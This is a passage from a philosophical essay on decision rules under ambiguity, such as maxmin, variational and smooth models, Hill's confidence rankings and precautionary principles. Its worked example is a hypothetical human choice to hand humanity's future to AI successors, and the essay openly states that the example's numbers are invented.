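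The family that Maccheroni and colleagues describe includes a well-known special case, the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, which are widely used in macroeconomics and finance. The penalty is a constant θ times the relative entropy of the prior, a standard measure of how far one probability function is from a reference function. With 0.8 as the reference and θ = 40, the fringe prior has a penalty of about 62, which is enough to neutralise it. But a prior of 0.25 has a penalty of only 28, so Handover is worth 53 under that prior and loses. The moderately sceptical prior therefore decides the matter even though the extreme one no longer affects it, and Handover wins only when θ reaches about 53.

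### Dividing by a degree of confidence

Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, use division instead of addition. They give each prior a degree of confidence φ(p), with 1 as the highest, and set a cut-off α₀ above zero. An option's value is

V(f) = min over p with φ(p) ≥ α₀ of (1/φ(p)) · Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Dividing a prior's expected utility by a small φ(p) makes it larger, so a prior that inspires little confidence is less likely to supply the minimum. This works only if utilities are zero or higher. If an option had a negative expected utility, dividing by a small φ(p) would make it more negative, and the least trusted priors would have the most influence.

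If the prior of 0.8 has a degree of confidence of 1, human control is again worth 60. Under the fringe prior, Handover is worth 1 divided by that prior's degree. The fringe prior stops blocking Handover if its degree is at most 1/60 or falls below the cut-off. A degree of 1/60 is very low, but other priors can have higher degrees without blocking Handover. For example, a prior of 0.3, under which Handover has an expected utility of 30, does not block Handover at any degree up to one half.

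A prior of exactly 0 represents certainty that the successors would be valueless. Handover then has an expected utility of 0, which is still 0 after division by any positive degree, so under the division method only the cut-off can keep that prior from determining the choice. Under the penalty method, a penalty of 60 is enough.

The result also depends on which outcome is assigned a utility of zero. In the example, it is a future with valueless successors. Suppose zero is instead a future full of suffering, 40 units worse. Valueless successors are now worth 40, human control 100 and valuable successors 140. Under the fringe prior, Handover has an expected utility of 41, so a degree of confidence of up to 0.41 is low enough, compared with 1/60 on the original scale. Yet the options' relative attractiveness hasn't changed, and neither can lead to the future full of suffering. A person would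 need a good reason for her choice of zero before relying on this formula. Moving the zero doesn't affect choices under the variational rule, because it adds the same amount to the value of both options.

### Averaging over the priors

Maxmin, the variational rule and Chateauneuf and Faro's rule all take a minimum, so it still makes no difference how many priors lie near 0.8. An average does take account of the crowd. In the smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005 and Hill describes in his survey, a second-order probability μ(p) says how likely each prior is to be the right one. The model computes an option's expected utility under each prior, transforms it with a function g, and averages the results:

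V(f) = Σₚ μ(p) · g(EUₚ(f)).

Here EUₚ(f) is the expected utility of f under p. (Economists usually write g as φ, but it is a different function from Chateauneuf and Faro's φ.) If g is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility with a single averaged prior. If g is concave, meaning that it flattens out as expected utility rises, low expected utilities pull the average down more than high ones raise it. The person then dislikes options whose expected utility varies widely across priors.

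Suppose the only priors are 0.8 and 0.01, and w is the weight on 0.01. With g(x) = x, Handover is worth 80(1 − w) + w, which is at least 60 as long as w is no more than about 25 per cent. With g(x) = −exp(−x/10), Handover wins or ties only if

(1 − w) · exp(−8) + w · exp(−0.1) ≤ exp(−6),

so w can be no more than about 0.24 per cent. A logarithm, g(x) = ln x, falls between the two and allows about 6.6 per cent.

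These limits are easier to picture as the sizes of committees whose members have equal weights. If one member holds the fringe prior and everyone else says 0.8, plain averaging permits Handover once the committee has four members. The logarithm requires 16 members, and the exponential function requires 423. Under the exponential function, a single sceptic can therefore prevail over hundreds of colleagues, even though the weighting is meant to limit her influence.

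Enthusiasts about AI successors have no influence under maxmin, but they gain some when priors are weighted. If everyone except the sceptic moves from 0.8 to 0.99, the highest tolerable weight on the fringe prior rises from 25 to 40 per cent with plain averaging. With the exponential function it rises only from 0.24 to 0.27 per cent, because a function this concave gives pessimists far more influence than enthusiasts.

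### When every outcome matters more

If multiplying every utility by ten is only a change of units, the penalties are multiplied by ten too and no decision changes. But suppose every outcome actually matters ten times as much, perhaps because the choice covers ten planets instead of one, while the person's opinion of each prior stays the same. Human control is now worth 600, valuable successors 1,000 and valueless ones 0.

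| Rule | What stops the fringe prior from blocking Handover | The same, with all utilities ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Variational | Penalty of at least 59 | Penalty of at least 590 |
| Chateauneuf and Faro | Degree of confidence of at most 1/60, or below the cut-off | No change |
| Smooth, g(x) = x | Weight of at most 25% | No change |
| Smooth, g(x) = ln x | Weight of at most 6.6% | No change |
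| Smooth, g(x) = −exp(−x/10) | Weight of at most 0.24% | Weight of at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

A fixed penalty becomes too small as the utilities grow. A penalty of 100 is ample at the original scale, but it no longer protects Handover once the utilities are about 1.7 times as large. At a large enough scale, any finite penalty is negligible next to the utilities, and the variational rule gives the same verdict as maxmin over all the priors with finite penalties. The exponential version of the smooth model also approaches maxmin, over all the priors with a weight above zero. In both models, the question of which priors to admit returns when the stakes are very high, because a fringe prior will then determine the verdict unless its penalty is infinite or its weight is exactly zero.

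Chateauneuf and Faro's verdict does not change, because the values of both options are multiplied by ten. Using the logarithm doesn't change the verdict either, since multiplying every expected utility by ten adds ln 10 to the value of each option. A person who uses either rule and permits Handover on one planet must also permit it on ten.

The variational rule can explain why Hill's governor refuses the large bet on the urn and accepts the small one, without needing a cautiousness function to select a set of priors. If the prior that gives a red ball a probability of 0.01 has a penalty of 1,000, the large bet comes to −99,000 under it, which is worse than the 0 from not betting, and the small bet comes to 900, which is better.

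Hill acknowledges that the variational rule and Chateauneuf and Faro's rule both depart from maxmin by letting willingness to bet depend on the stakes. He objects that neither comes with a principle like his own, that higher stakes demand more confidence, to explain why it should depend on them in that particular way. The objection has some force for Handover. The choice between a penalty and a divisor determines whether the sceptic gains power as the future at stake gets larger, so it should have a better justification than the convenience of a formula.

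### What do the numbers measure?

One of Hill's two further objections to weights is that they require people to say how much more confidence one prior deserves than another, which his purely ordinal ranking does not. With the exponential function, a weight of 0.2 per cent on the fringe prior permits Handover, while 0.3 per cent rules it out. Few people could say which figure expresses their confidence in a philosopher who doubts that machines can be conscious.

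Nau acknowledges the difficulty, quoting Freeling, who had worked for many months with a related kind of weighting and still could not write down a function that accurately described anyone's probability. Nau measures confidence by how much a person will bet at given odds, which works well for horse races but less well for questions that nobody may ever settle. Hill's approach also needs some numbers, because someone has to match levels of stakes with sets of priors, but he gives that job to policymakers and asks the experts only for the ranking. *Confidence and ambiguity* describes a rule that combines the two approaches by giving each prior a numerical degree of implausibility and using sets of priors that vary with the stakes.

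Hill's other objection, which he also makes to credal sets, is that the penalties mix beliefs with tastes. If two people have the same utilities, the one with lower penalties values uncertain options no more highly than the other, and sometimes less. A penalty of 40 for the fringe prior puts Handover at 41 and blocks it, but an expert who reports that penalty may find the prior fairly plausible or may only be unwilling to take any chance on it. Hill finds the same problem in Chateauneuf and Faro's degrees of confidence. He also notes that Nau's model does not separate the ranking of beliefs from how cautiously a person uses them.

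The smooth model seems to do better here. The second-order probability μ represents what the person believes, and the function g represents her attitude to uncertainty. But Hill asks why someone who can assign precise probabilities to the priors doesn't simply average them into one. If she gives the prior of 0.8 a weight of 90 per cent and the prior of 0.01 a weight of 10 per cent, the averaged probability of valuable successors is 0.721. A Bayesian would use that figure and hand over. If the person refuses given the same numbers, she must be treating a chance of a chance differently from the single chance it amounts to, as if a 20 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance of a prize were not worth the same as a 10 per cent chance of it.

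Marinacci has defended the model by distinguishing physical uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of how the world works. The priors describe the first and μ the second, and a person may reasonably dislike one more than the other. Hill replies with three situations. In the first, experts confidently report a probability distribution that reflects pure randomness. In the second, they are just as confident in the same distribution, but it reflects only their ignorance. In the third, it also reflects their ignorance, and they report it only because someone has pressed them for a figure. The experts are equally confident in the first two situations and much less confident in the third, yet the smooth model lets a policymaker treat the first two differently and makes her treat the last two alike.

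The distinction causes a more basic problem for Handover. Whether a given kind of machine is conscious seems to be an unknown fact, not the outcome of a random process. Suppose the same is true of whether successors would be valuable. Each hypothesis then gives a probability of 1 or 0 that they would be, and a best estimate of 0.8 becomes a weight of 80 per cent on the hypothesis that gives 1 and 20 per cent on the one that gives 0. With the exponential function, Handover is then as good as a sure outcome worth 16, and human control is much better. If the 0.8 were a known physical chance, Handover would be worth 80. The overall probability is the same in both cases and no sceptic has joined the committee, so the result depends entirely on how she divides her uncertainty between the two levels.

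Bradley instead takes the priors to be objective chances and g to be an attitude to chance. Hill points out that the person is then an ordinary Bayesian about her own uncertainty, and the model no longer covers the case in which she cannot settle on a precise probability.

### Why a weight may still be better than a boundary

Someone who prefers weights can accept much of this and still argue that weighting makes a person's small mistakes less harmful. If the penalty on the fringe prior rises from 58 to 60, Handover's value rises from 59 to 61. This changes her choice, but only where the two options are nearly equal by her own standards, so a small mistake does her little harm. The same is true in the smooth model, where weights of 0.2 and 0.3 per cent make Handover as good as a sure outcome worth about 61 and 58 respectively. By contrast, with the reliability threshold, a change of 0.01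 moved Handover's value from 1 to 65.

This weakens Hill's first objection, because rough weights are good enough unless the decision is close. But it is a weaker reply to his own model than to a single threshold, because a continuous ranking has no such jumps either. Weights have the clearest advantage when no other prior lies between the fringe prior and the rest of the committee.

Chateauneuf and Faro's cut-off can bring the jump back. If the cut-off is 0.1, a fringe prior with a degree of confidence of exactly 0.1 puts Handover at 10, but if the degree is just below 0.1, the prior drops out and Handover is at 80. A cut-off of 1/80 or less would prevent this for the prior of 0.01, because Handover would reach 80 before the prior dropped out. But a prior of exactly 0 keeps Handover at 0 until the prior's degree of confidence falls below the cut-off, however low the cut-off is.

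## The case for leaving priors unranked

Confidence rankings and second-order weights both require someone to judge how much each prior should count. One person might refuse to judge this because she thinks a live possibility of total and permanent loss should settle the decision, however few people take it seriously. Another might keep the sceptic's prior in the set but replace maxmin with a less pessimistic rule. A third might give up sets of priors and use a single probability. The arguments for these positions concern decisions in general or climate policy, so applying them to Handover extends them. The numbers in the Handover example are still invented.

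### If the loss would be total and permanent

A person could agree that worst-case reasoning is far too timid for everyday choices and still think it right for deciding whether AI should replace humanity. If the successors have no value, nothing later can make up for the loss, and nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Humanity may forgo a better future by keeping control, but it still has a good one.

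John Rawls defended worst-case reasoning for a choice with a similar structure. He asked which principles people would pick for their society if they did not know their own position in it. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter 2024) reconstructs his argument as a choice between two well-defined alternatives, made by someone who cannot say how likely she is to end up in the worst position. That position would be acceptable under one alternative and catastrophic under the other, and she cannot revise her decision later. Henry Shue applied the argument to climate policy, warning that a gamble on weak emissions cuts might be the last gamble possible. Irreversible Handover fits the pattern well, because one option guarantees 60 and the other could yield 0.

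Stephen Gardiner built a "core" precautionary principle out of Rawls's conditions in 2006. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four conditions for choosing the option with the best worst outcome:

- Knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
- The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
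- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The encyclopedia also gives an example of why the rule needs conditions. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on the state of the world, and another yields 15 or 5. The rule selects the first, which means forgoing a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

For Handover, the second condition is the hardest to meet. Shiller wanted to replace humanity because artificial lives could go significantly better than human ones, so he would care a lot about the difference between 60 and 100. Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. But someone who thinks the permanent loss of all value is such an outcome should also reject the utilities in the example, since on that scale a large enough chance of 100 compensates for any chance of 0. Appealing to incommensurable values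 does not put the precautionary principle beyond criticism either. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Martin Peterson's impossibility results against the principle to cover such values, as well as cases of deep uncertainty.

Gardiner's rule compares the options' worst outcomes, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's compares their lowest expected utilities. The best estimate of 0.8 already leaves a 20 per cent chance that successors would have no value. If that chance is realistic, Handover's worst outcome is 0, and Gardiner's rule selects human control even if the whole committee agrees on 0.8. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for this kind of reasoning, aversion to ambiguity and avoidance of risk. On the first, people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. On the second, they should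 pay more attention to worse scenarios. A person moved by risk has little use for a ranking of priors, because the risk under the committee's most respected prior is already enough for her to reject Handover.

This makes precaution harder to rebut than the fringe prior, since removing the sceptic from the committee does not help. It also makes precaution very demanding, because even a committee that agreed on a probability of 0.99 would have to keep human control unless it could dismiss the remaining 1 per cent as unrealistic.

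### What counts as realistic

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a threat must pass a minimum threshold of plausibility before precaution applies. Without a threshold, any imagined catastrophe would call for action. His example is the fear that 5G networks will do enormous damage to health, which seems to have no credible scientific basis and so does not pass, however bad the damage would be. He lists several things that help show a threat is realistic, including a good understanding of the mechanism, independent lines of evidence, the level and quality of expert consensus, and historical precedents.

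Hopster applies the threshold to probabilities as well as outcomes. If the probability of a catastrophe lies between 0.001 and 10 per cent, and the whole range is realistic on scientific grounds, he recommends preparing for 10 per cent. In the Handover example, the chance of valueless successors runs from 1 to 99 per cent across the widest set. A defender of precaution who follows Hopster must ask whether 99 per cent is realistic, which amounts to asking whether the fringe prior belongs in the set. Hopster's threshold can therefore exclude fringe priors, much as Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold does.

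Hopster's version even has something like Hill's sensitivity to stakes. Once a threat has passed the threshold, precaution against a worse harm requires less evidence. But a worse outcome doesn't lower the threshold itself. So this form of precaution does rank possibilities, at least into realistic and unrealistic ones. Hopster accepts that the boundary may be vague and contested, but points out that there are clear cases on both sides.

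Hopster also has to say how doubts about the evidence affect the threshold. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson objected that if one multiplies the probability of a harm by the probability that the estimate is sound, shakier evidence calls for less precaution. Hopster replies that multiplication is correct if one holds fixed the worst realistic outcome. Shaky evidence might otherwise mean that something worse could happen, but fixing the worst outcome rules that out.

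Total loss of value is about as bad as an outcome can be, so the reply suits Handover. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the sceptic is right and a 98 per cent chance that the best estimate is. The sceptic's view then adds about 2 percentage points to the probability of valueless successors, and the best estimate adds nearly 20. The total passes any threshold below about 22 per cent, and the sceptic's view has little effect on it.

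Steigleder and his co-authors raise a different objection, about the safe option. They argue that climate ethicists have treated climate policy as a choice between a catastrophe and a modest cost, although nobody knows in enough detail what a working decarbonised energy system would look like, and the measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own. The Handover example similarly assumes that human control is worth 60 for certain. If it is also realistic that humanity will destroy itself, keeping control does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, and comparing worst outcomes may produce a tie. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions even about the core cases.

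### Keeping the wide set without maxmin

Maximality builds on the unanimity requirement from the discussion of Hill's model. This rule permits an option unless some single alternative does better under every prior. On the widest set of priors, Handover's advantage over human control ranges from −59 to +39, so maximality permits both options. It would still permit both if human control were worth anything between 1 and 99.

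*Should you go with your best guess?* defends wide sets combined with maximality. A precise estimate is arbitrary when many considerations conflict and the evidence gives no reason to weigh them one way rather than another. The boundaries of a set are arbitrary too, but the essay holds that they are less arbitrary than a single number. A little new evidence should therefore often leave the judgement unchanged. Its example is someone who cannot say whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If an open letter in favour of a pause goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, she has slightly more reason to support a pause but may still be unable to say which effect it would have. Similarly, making Handover better by 10 under every prior changes the range to −49 to +49, and maximality still permits both options.

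She can then choose on other grounds. The essay suggests moral considerations that do not depend on total welfare, such as constraints on what one may do to others, or further thought about how to decide. With Handover, she might ask whether anyone has the right to end human control on behalf of people who object. Adding the fringe prior to a committee whose members range from 0.75 to 0.85 makes human control permissible, but it cannot make Handover impermissible.

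Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is slightly stricter. It permits an option only if that option has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. (Levi adds further conditions that depend on the agent's values.) With two options, the rule agrees with maximality, but with three they can disagree. Suppose humans and AI successors could share control, with a result worth 65 if the successors are valuable and 45 if they are not. Sharing is better than Handover only under priors below about 0.56, and better than human control only under priors above 0.75. Neither alternative is better than sharing under every prior, so maximality permits sharing. But no prior is both below 0.56 and above 0.75, so sharing is never the best of the three, and E-admissibility excludes it.

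Someone who wants a verdict might add a default. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior. If human control is the status quo, the fringe prior is again enough to block a handover. The default can still lead to a different choice from maxmin. If the committee also includes the earlier member who expects human control to end in ruin, maxmin selects Handover, but the default keeps human control because the sceptic about successors still favours it. The default also protects whoever is already in charge, so if AI successors governed, a single enthusiast at 0.99 would be enough to keep them in power.

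The Hurwicz rule also gives a verdict, by taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. On the widest set, it favours Handover only if the weight on the worst case is at most about 0.40. The enthusiast's prior, the most optimistic in the set, now has some influence, since lowering it from 0.99 to 0.85 would lower the limit to about 0.30. But the many priors near 0.8 still have no influence, so the verdict depends on two fringe priors and a weight that someone has to choose.

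For each option, minimax regret finds the largest amount by which the person could fall short of the best alternative, and it picks the option for which this amount is smallest. The encyclopedia applies the rule to outcomes, but the rule also works with expected utilities. Handover could fall short by 59 under the prior of 0.01, and human control by 39 under the prior of 0.99, so she keeps human control. The rule requires no explicit choice of weight, but in this example it always agrees with an equal mixture of worst and best cases, because both favour Handover exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 0.6.

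| Rule | Priors from 0.75 to 0.85 | Priors from 0.01 to 0.99 | Priors from 0.40 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Handover | Human control | Human control |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Handover | Either | Either |
| Default to human control | Handover | Human control | Human control |
| Equal mixture, or minimax regret | Handover | Human control | Handover |

The decision rules agree on the narrow set of priors and disagree on the wide ones, so a person who leaves her priors unranked has to defend her choice of rule instead of a ranking. Maximality and E-admissibility limit the sceptic most, because under either rule a single prior is not enough to forbid Handover, but they do this by leaving the decision open.

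### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that the search for a rule cannot succeed, because a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities. He admits that this can seem wrong. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag, it is natural to put the chance that the next object is toothpaste within a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent. But Elga asks how someone with such a range should bet.

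Suppose her range for rain tomorrow is also 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows that she will be offered A and then immediately B, that her opinion about rain will not change in between, and that she cares only about money. Accepting both bets earns her $5 whatever the weather, and rejecting both earns nothing. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would reject both.

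Nobody with a single probability for rain would turn down both bets, since A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and B is favourable if it is above 0.4. But with a range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is unfavourable under some prior, and a permissive rule lets her turn down one and then the other.

Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint, 45 per cent, but then she must value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which defeats the purpose of having a range. Her range could narrow whenever she acts, so that rejecting A commits her to thinking rain likely. But then putting on a poncho would also have to make her more confident of rain, although it tells her nothing about the weather. She could instead plan to accept B after rejecting A, or treat rejecting both as an irrational sequence of permissible acts. Elga answers that once A is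 gone, B offers her the same money on the same terms as if she had never been offered A, so if she cares only about money, rationality cannot require different choices in the two cases.

Levi accepts the result that Elga finds absurd, as he sees no obligation to use the same probability distribution for both choices. Elga concedes that he has no further argument for his premise and can only invite readers to imagine the case vividly.

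Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga judges each bet as if the other did not exist. A person who knows that both are coming should think ahead. Suppose she uses maxmin. If she rejects A, she will also reject B, because B alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, and she will end with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, while the two together guarantee her $5. She therefore accepts both bets, since $5 is better than nothing.

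Chandler proves that a bettor who follows maxmin never rejects both bets, whatever the range, provided she is certain that she will choose rationally later, remember her first choice and keep the same opinion about rain. Hill's rule also passes the test, at least with these bets. A alone and B alone both have a worst outcome of −$10, so the rule uses the same set for both, and the same reasoning applies.

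Chandler shows that E-admissibility and maximality, by contrast, can each permit the agent to reject both bets even when she looks ahead. So the rules that most limit the sceptic about successors are the most exposed to Elga's argument, while maxmin, which gives the sceptic a veto, is not exposed to it.

### Would a decision rule choose itself?

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, doubts that arguments like Elga's prove much, because they test a decision rule on one unlucky sequence of choices. A rule that does badly there may do well in other cases. Weighing those cases against one another itself requires a decision rule, and to be fair to the rule being tested, Pettigrew uses that same rule. He asks whether someone who followed it would choose to keep following it. If a theory of rationality is correct, he argues, it cannot be irrational to use it.

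In his main test, a person knows she will choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of two states is actual. The four payoffs are numbers between 0 and 1, and she treats every combination as equally likely. She has a range for the probability of the first state. Before learning the payoffs, she chooses which rule to use.

Ordinary expected utility recommends itself. Maxmin does not when the range of probabilities starts at 0 or runs from 0.1 to 0.3. In those cases, maxmin has a lower worst-case expected payoff than betting on the midpoint of the range, so the midpoint rule is better by maxmin's own standard. E-admissibility and maximality do even worse. For the ranges that Pettigrew examines, the midpoint rule has a higher expected payoff than either of them under every prior in the set. Of the six rules for imprecise probabilities that he tests, only the midpoint rule always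 recommends itself, because it is expected utility with a single probability, the midpoint.

This result does little to help with a fringe prior, which can pull the midpoint below break-even, as it did in the example of Gajdos and colleagues' method. A sceptic has nearly as much power over the midpoint as they had under maxmin, where they held a veto. Someone persuaded by Pettigrew would do better to form a single probability directly than to take the midpoint of a range that anyone can widen with an extreme prior.

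The test also relies on a precise probability distribution over the choices she might face. *Should you go with your best guess?* objects to comparisons of this kind. Even if certain beliefs earn more on average over a set of toy problems, we still need to know which distribution describes the real ones, and a person with imprecise beliefs may have no precise answer. Pettigrew varies the set-up in two further examples and gets the same result, but both still assume two options or two states. He does not test confidence rankings, so we don't know from his results whether someone using Hill's rule would choose it.

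A person who accepts a single probability weights the fringe view only in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, as in averaging over priors. She needs no ranking or penalty, and there is no cut-off at which the sceptic's view suddenly starts to matter.

But Elga's argument does not show which number she should use. He says the same evidence may permit more than one precise probability function, so a person at 0.8 and a sceptic at 0.01 might both be rational. Each can decide alone without difficulty, but they cannot both get their way on humanity's future, and requiring precise probabilities does not determine which number a society should act on.

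## Does the largest decision call for the widest set?

Hill's ranking lets a person leave the fringe prior out of small decisions and bring it back for large ones. Irreversible Handover is about as large as a decision can be, so the ranking may offer no protection from the sceptic's veto in the case where it matters most.

### Why the fringe prior comes back

This conclusion follows from two conditions on the cautiousness function D in Hill's 2013 model, though Hill does not draw it. D assigns every set in the ranking to some level of stakes, and it never moves to a narrower set as the stakes rise. Suppose the fringe prior belongs to some set C in the ranking. By the first condition, D(r) = C for some level of stakes r. By the second, D(s) contains C, and therefore the fringe prior, for every s above r. If C is the outermost set, D(s) = C from r upwards.

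Neither condition settles how high r is. Placing Handover above r takes a further premise, though one that is hard to deny. In a footnote, Hill remarks that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. Because he measures stakes by an option's worst outcome, irreversibility can raise them only by making that outcome worse. Valueless successors might mean a bad century for humanity if humans could later remove them, but if nobody could, everything that would have followed would be lost. The function has to use the outermost set at some level of stakes, so someone who thinks this loss is not serious enough for that set must have something worse in mind.

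A decision maker may not be free to choose which set she uses. If her utilities have a lowest point, Hill's proof assigns the outermost set to any option that could reach it. So if she thinks nothing could be worse than the permanent loss of all value, she must judge Handover, which could lead to that loss, on the outermost set, however bold she is.

The relief from excessive caution that Hill claims for his model does not help here, because it concerns only small bets.

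### A cautiousness function for the example

We can apply this to Handover by giving the person in the example the following cautiousness function. Its cut-offs are invented, like the other figures.

| Worst outcome of the option | Priors used for "successors are valuable" |
|---|---|
| 60 or more | 0.8 only |
| From 20 up to 60 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Below 20 | 0.01 to 0.99 |

Human control is certain to be worth 60, so she judges it with the single prior of 0.8, although any prior would give the same value. Handover could turn out to be worth 0, so she judges it with the priors from 0.01 to 0.99. Its lowest expected utility over those priors is 1, which is less than 60, so she refuses handover. Ordinary maxmin over the outermost set gives the same two values and the same answer.

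The function does change smaller choices. Suppose humans keep control and consider an expensive programme to protect the welfare of AI systems. It would raise the value of the future from 60 to 64 if minds like the successors' can have valuable lives, and lower it to 56 if they cannot. Because the worst outcome is 56, she uses the priors from 0.65 to 0.95. The programme's lowest expected utility is then 0.65 × 64 + 0.35 × 56 = 61.2, so she adopts it. Under ordinary maxmin with 0.01 in the set, it would be worth about 56 and she would reject it. So she can take AI minds seriously in everyday policy, but the sceptic still has a veto over Handover.

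If human control could also end in extinction, its worst outcome would be 0 too. She would then have to judge both options using the outermost set, and her choice would depend on comparing fringe views about each, as it does under maxmin.

### A bolder function

A defender of Hill's model can reply that the person in the example is too cautious. In Hill's own example, Ann and Bob have the same ranking and consider the same $1 billion bet on a black ball from an urn they know nothing about. Ann uses every probability from 0 to 1, while Bob uses only those from 0.25 to 0.75. Bob has no more information than Ann, but he is more willing to rely on beliefs he holds with limited confidence. Hill regards this as a difference in values, and the model does not imply that either of them is mistaken. Hill also proves that, of two people with the same utilities and the same ranking, one is more averse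 to choosing without confidence exactly when her set of probabilities contains the other's at every level of stakes.

Someone like Bob might use the priors from 0.65 to 0.95 for every worst outcome from 0 up to 60, and keep the outermost set for outcomes below 0. Handover is then worth 65, and he accepts it.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, which applies Hill's approach to hurricane insurance, suggests softening maxmin in this way, with a function that requires only moderate confidence over a wide range of stakes. In its example, stakes run from 0 to 1, and only those above 0.9 require high confidence. An insurer about to sell its only contract puts its stakes at 0.75. The contract could ruin the insurer, but no one's life depends on it and a failure would harm nothing outside the business. Lives would depend on a handover, and a failure would cause wider harm, so its stakes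 would presumably be above 0.9. Even this function, which its designers consider only moderately averse to ambiguity, would then require high confidence.

Unlike deleting the fringe prior, using a bolder function keeps it in the ranking, so it still applies to options with worse possible outcomes. Suppose failed successors would suffer slightly, so that failure is worth −10 instead of 0. The bolder function now selects the outermost set, and Handover's lowest expected utility is 1 − 9.9 = −8.9. Someone who had deleted every prior below 0.65 would calculate it as 61.5 and hand over.

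This makes the bolder function fragile. The worst outcome sets the stakes however improbable it is, and in Hill's model a state of the world drops out only if what happens in it never affects the person's preferences. A state with suffering successors therefore counts if even one prior in the outermost set gives it a one-in-a-million chance. Handover's worst outcome then falls below 0, which brings in the whole outermost set, including the sceptic's 0.01. Whoever holds that one-in-a-million prior may even agree with the majority that successors would almost certainly be valuable.

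Boldness also affects decisions unrelated to AI, because the function depends on stakes, not subject matter. Suppose a new technology would raise the value of the human future from 60 to 70 if it is safe and destroy everything if it is not. The person's middle set puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent at most, and her outermost set at 50 per cent at most. If she uses the middle set for Handover, she must also use it here. The technology's worst-case expected value is then 66.5, so she should adopt it. With the outermost set, that value would be 35. But someone who merely finds the sceptic about machine consciousness unconvincing disagrees with one prior, which gives her no reason to become less cautious about dangerous technology.

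### A ranking that ends earlier

She could say that 0.01 should never have been in her ranking. If her outermost set runs from 0.65 to 0.95, Handover is worth 65 and no rise in the stakes can bring in a lower prior. This is the same as deleting the fringe prior. Every prior in her outermost set is now at least 0.65, so she believes the probability is at least that high with as much confidence as her ranking can express. She would have to rely on that belief even if the stakes were a thousand times higher than Handover's.

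Hill's definitions require every set in the ranking to govern some possible choice, so a compromise that keeps 0.01 in the ranking but chooses a cautiousness function that never uses a set containing it is ruled out. Avoiding those sets means removing them, which leaves a shorter ranking.

The insurance example shows why it matters where a ranking ends. The insurer has ten models, whose estimates of the probability that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021 range from 0.0061 to 0.0092. It builds a series of widening intervals around the best model's estimate, 0.0070, and sorts them into levels of low, medium and high confidence. It then uses the narrowest interval in the level the stakes require. The contract pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes, and the insurer must charge at least the expected payout plus $5,000 for the capital it holds.

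A weighted average of the models gives a minimum price of $5,720, and medium confidence gives $5,760. By the same formula, high confidence would give $5,910, only about 3 per cent more than the average. Caution adds little to the price here because the intervals stop where the models' estimates stop. Yet *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* notes that, as a matter of logic, the full range from 0 to 1 always belongs to the highest level of confidence, or to an unstated level above it. An insurer that used the full range would have to charge at least $105,000 for a contract that pays at most $100,000.

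The widest of the ten intervals never affects the price. It reaches 0.0092, but it shares the top level with an interval that stops at 0.0091, and the insurer always uses the narrower of the two. By Hill's definitions, the wider interval would not be in the ranking. Someone could effectively delete the fringe prior in the same way, without saying so, by grouping its set with a narrower one.

Everyone can be certain that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but this does not require anyone to put the prior of 0.01 back in the set, because every prior in a narrower set also lies in that range. A person who leaves 0.01 out needs some other reason, and that reason would also have justified leaving it out of a single credal set under ordinary maxmin. Her ranking still lets her be bolder in small decisions, but it does not prevent the sceptic's prior from determining the large one.

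### Another measure of stakes

Handover ranks near the top on most of the other measures of stakes that Hill mentions. Its best outcome is 100, the gap between its best and worst outcomes is also 100, and its worst outcome is the worst on the menu.

A more promising measure is the probability that an option falls below some threshold. Hill allows either the lowest or the highest such probability, taken over either the smallest or the largest set in the ranking. With a threshold of 20, Handover's chance of falling below it is 20 per cent on the smallest set, which contains only the prior of 0.8. On the largest set, the chance ranges from 1 to 99 per cent. The sceptic determines the stakes if we use the highest chance, and the enthusiast at 0.99 does if we use the lowest. In the second case, Handover can seem safe enough not to require the largest set, and an enthusiast who had no influence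 under maxmin would have made it permissible. The smallest set excludes both the sceptic and the enthusiast, but a 20 per cent chance of losing everything still looks like very high stakes.

In his 2016 paper, Hill attaches stakes to the choice between two options and allows those stakes to depend on the status quo. One could then measure Handover's stakes by how far its worst outcome falls below the future that humanity already expects. Handover could lose 60 if human control is worth 60, but only 5 if human control is certain to be worth 5. To match the earlier cut-offs, a possible loss of more than 40 would call for the outermost set, and a smaller loss would call for the priors from 0.65 to 0.95. The person then rejects Handover when the human future is good but accepts it when that future is nearly worthless.

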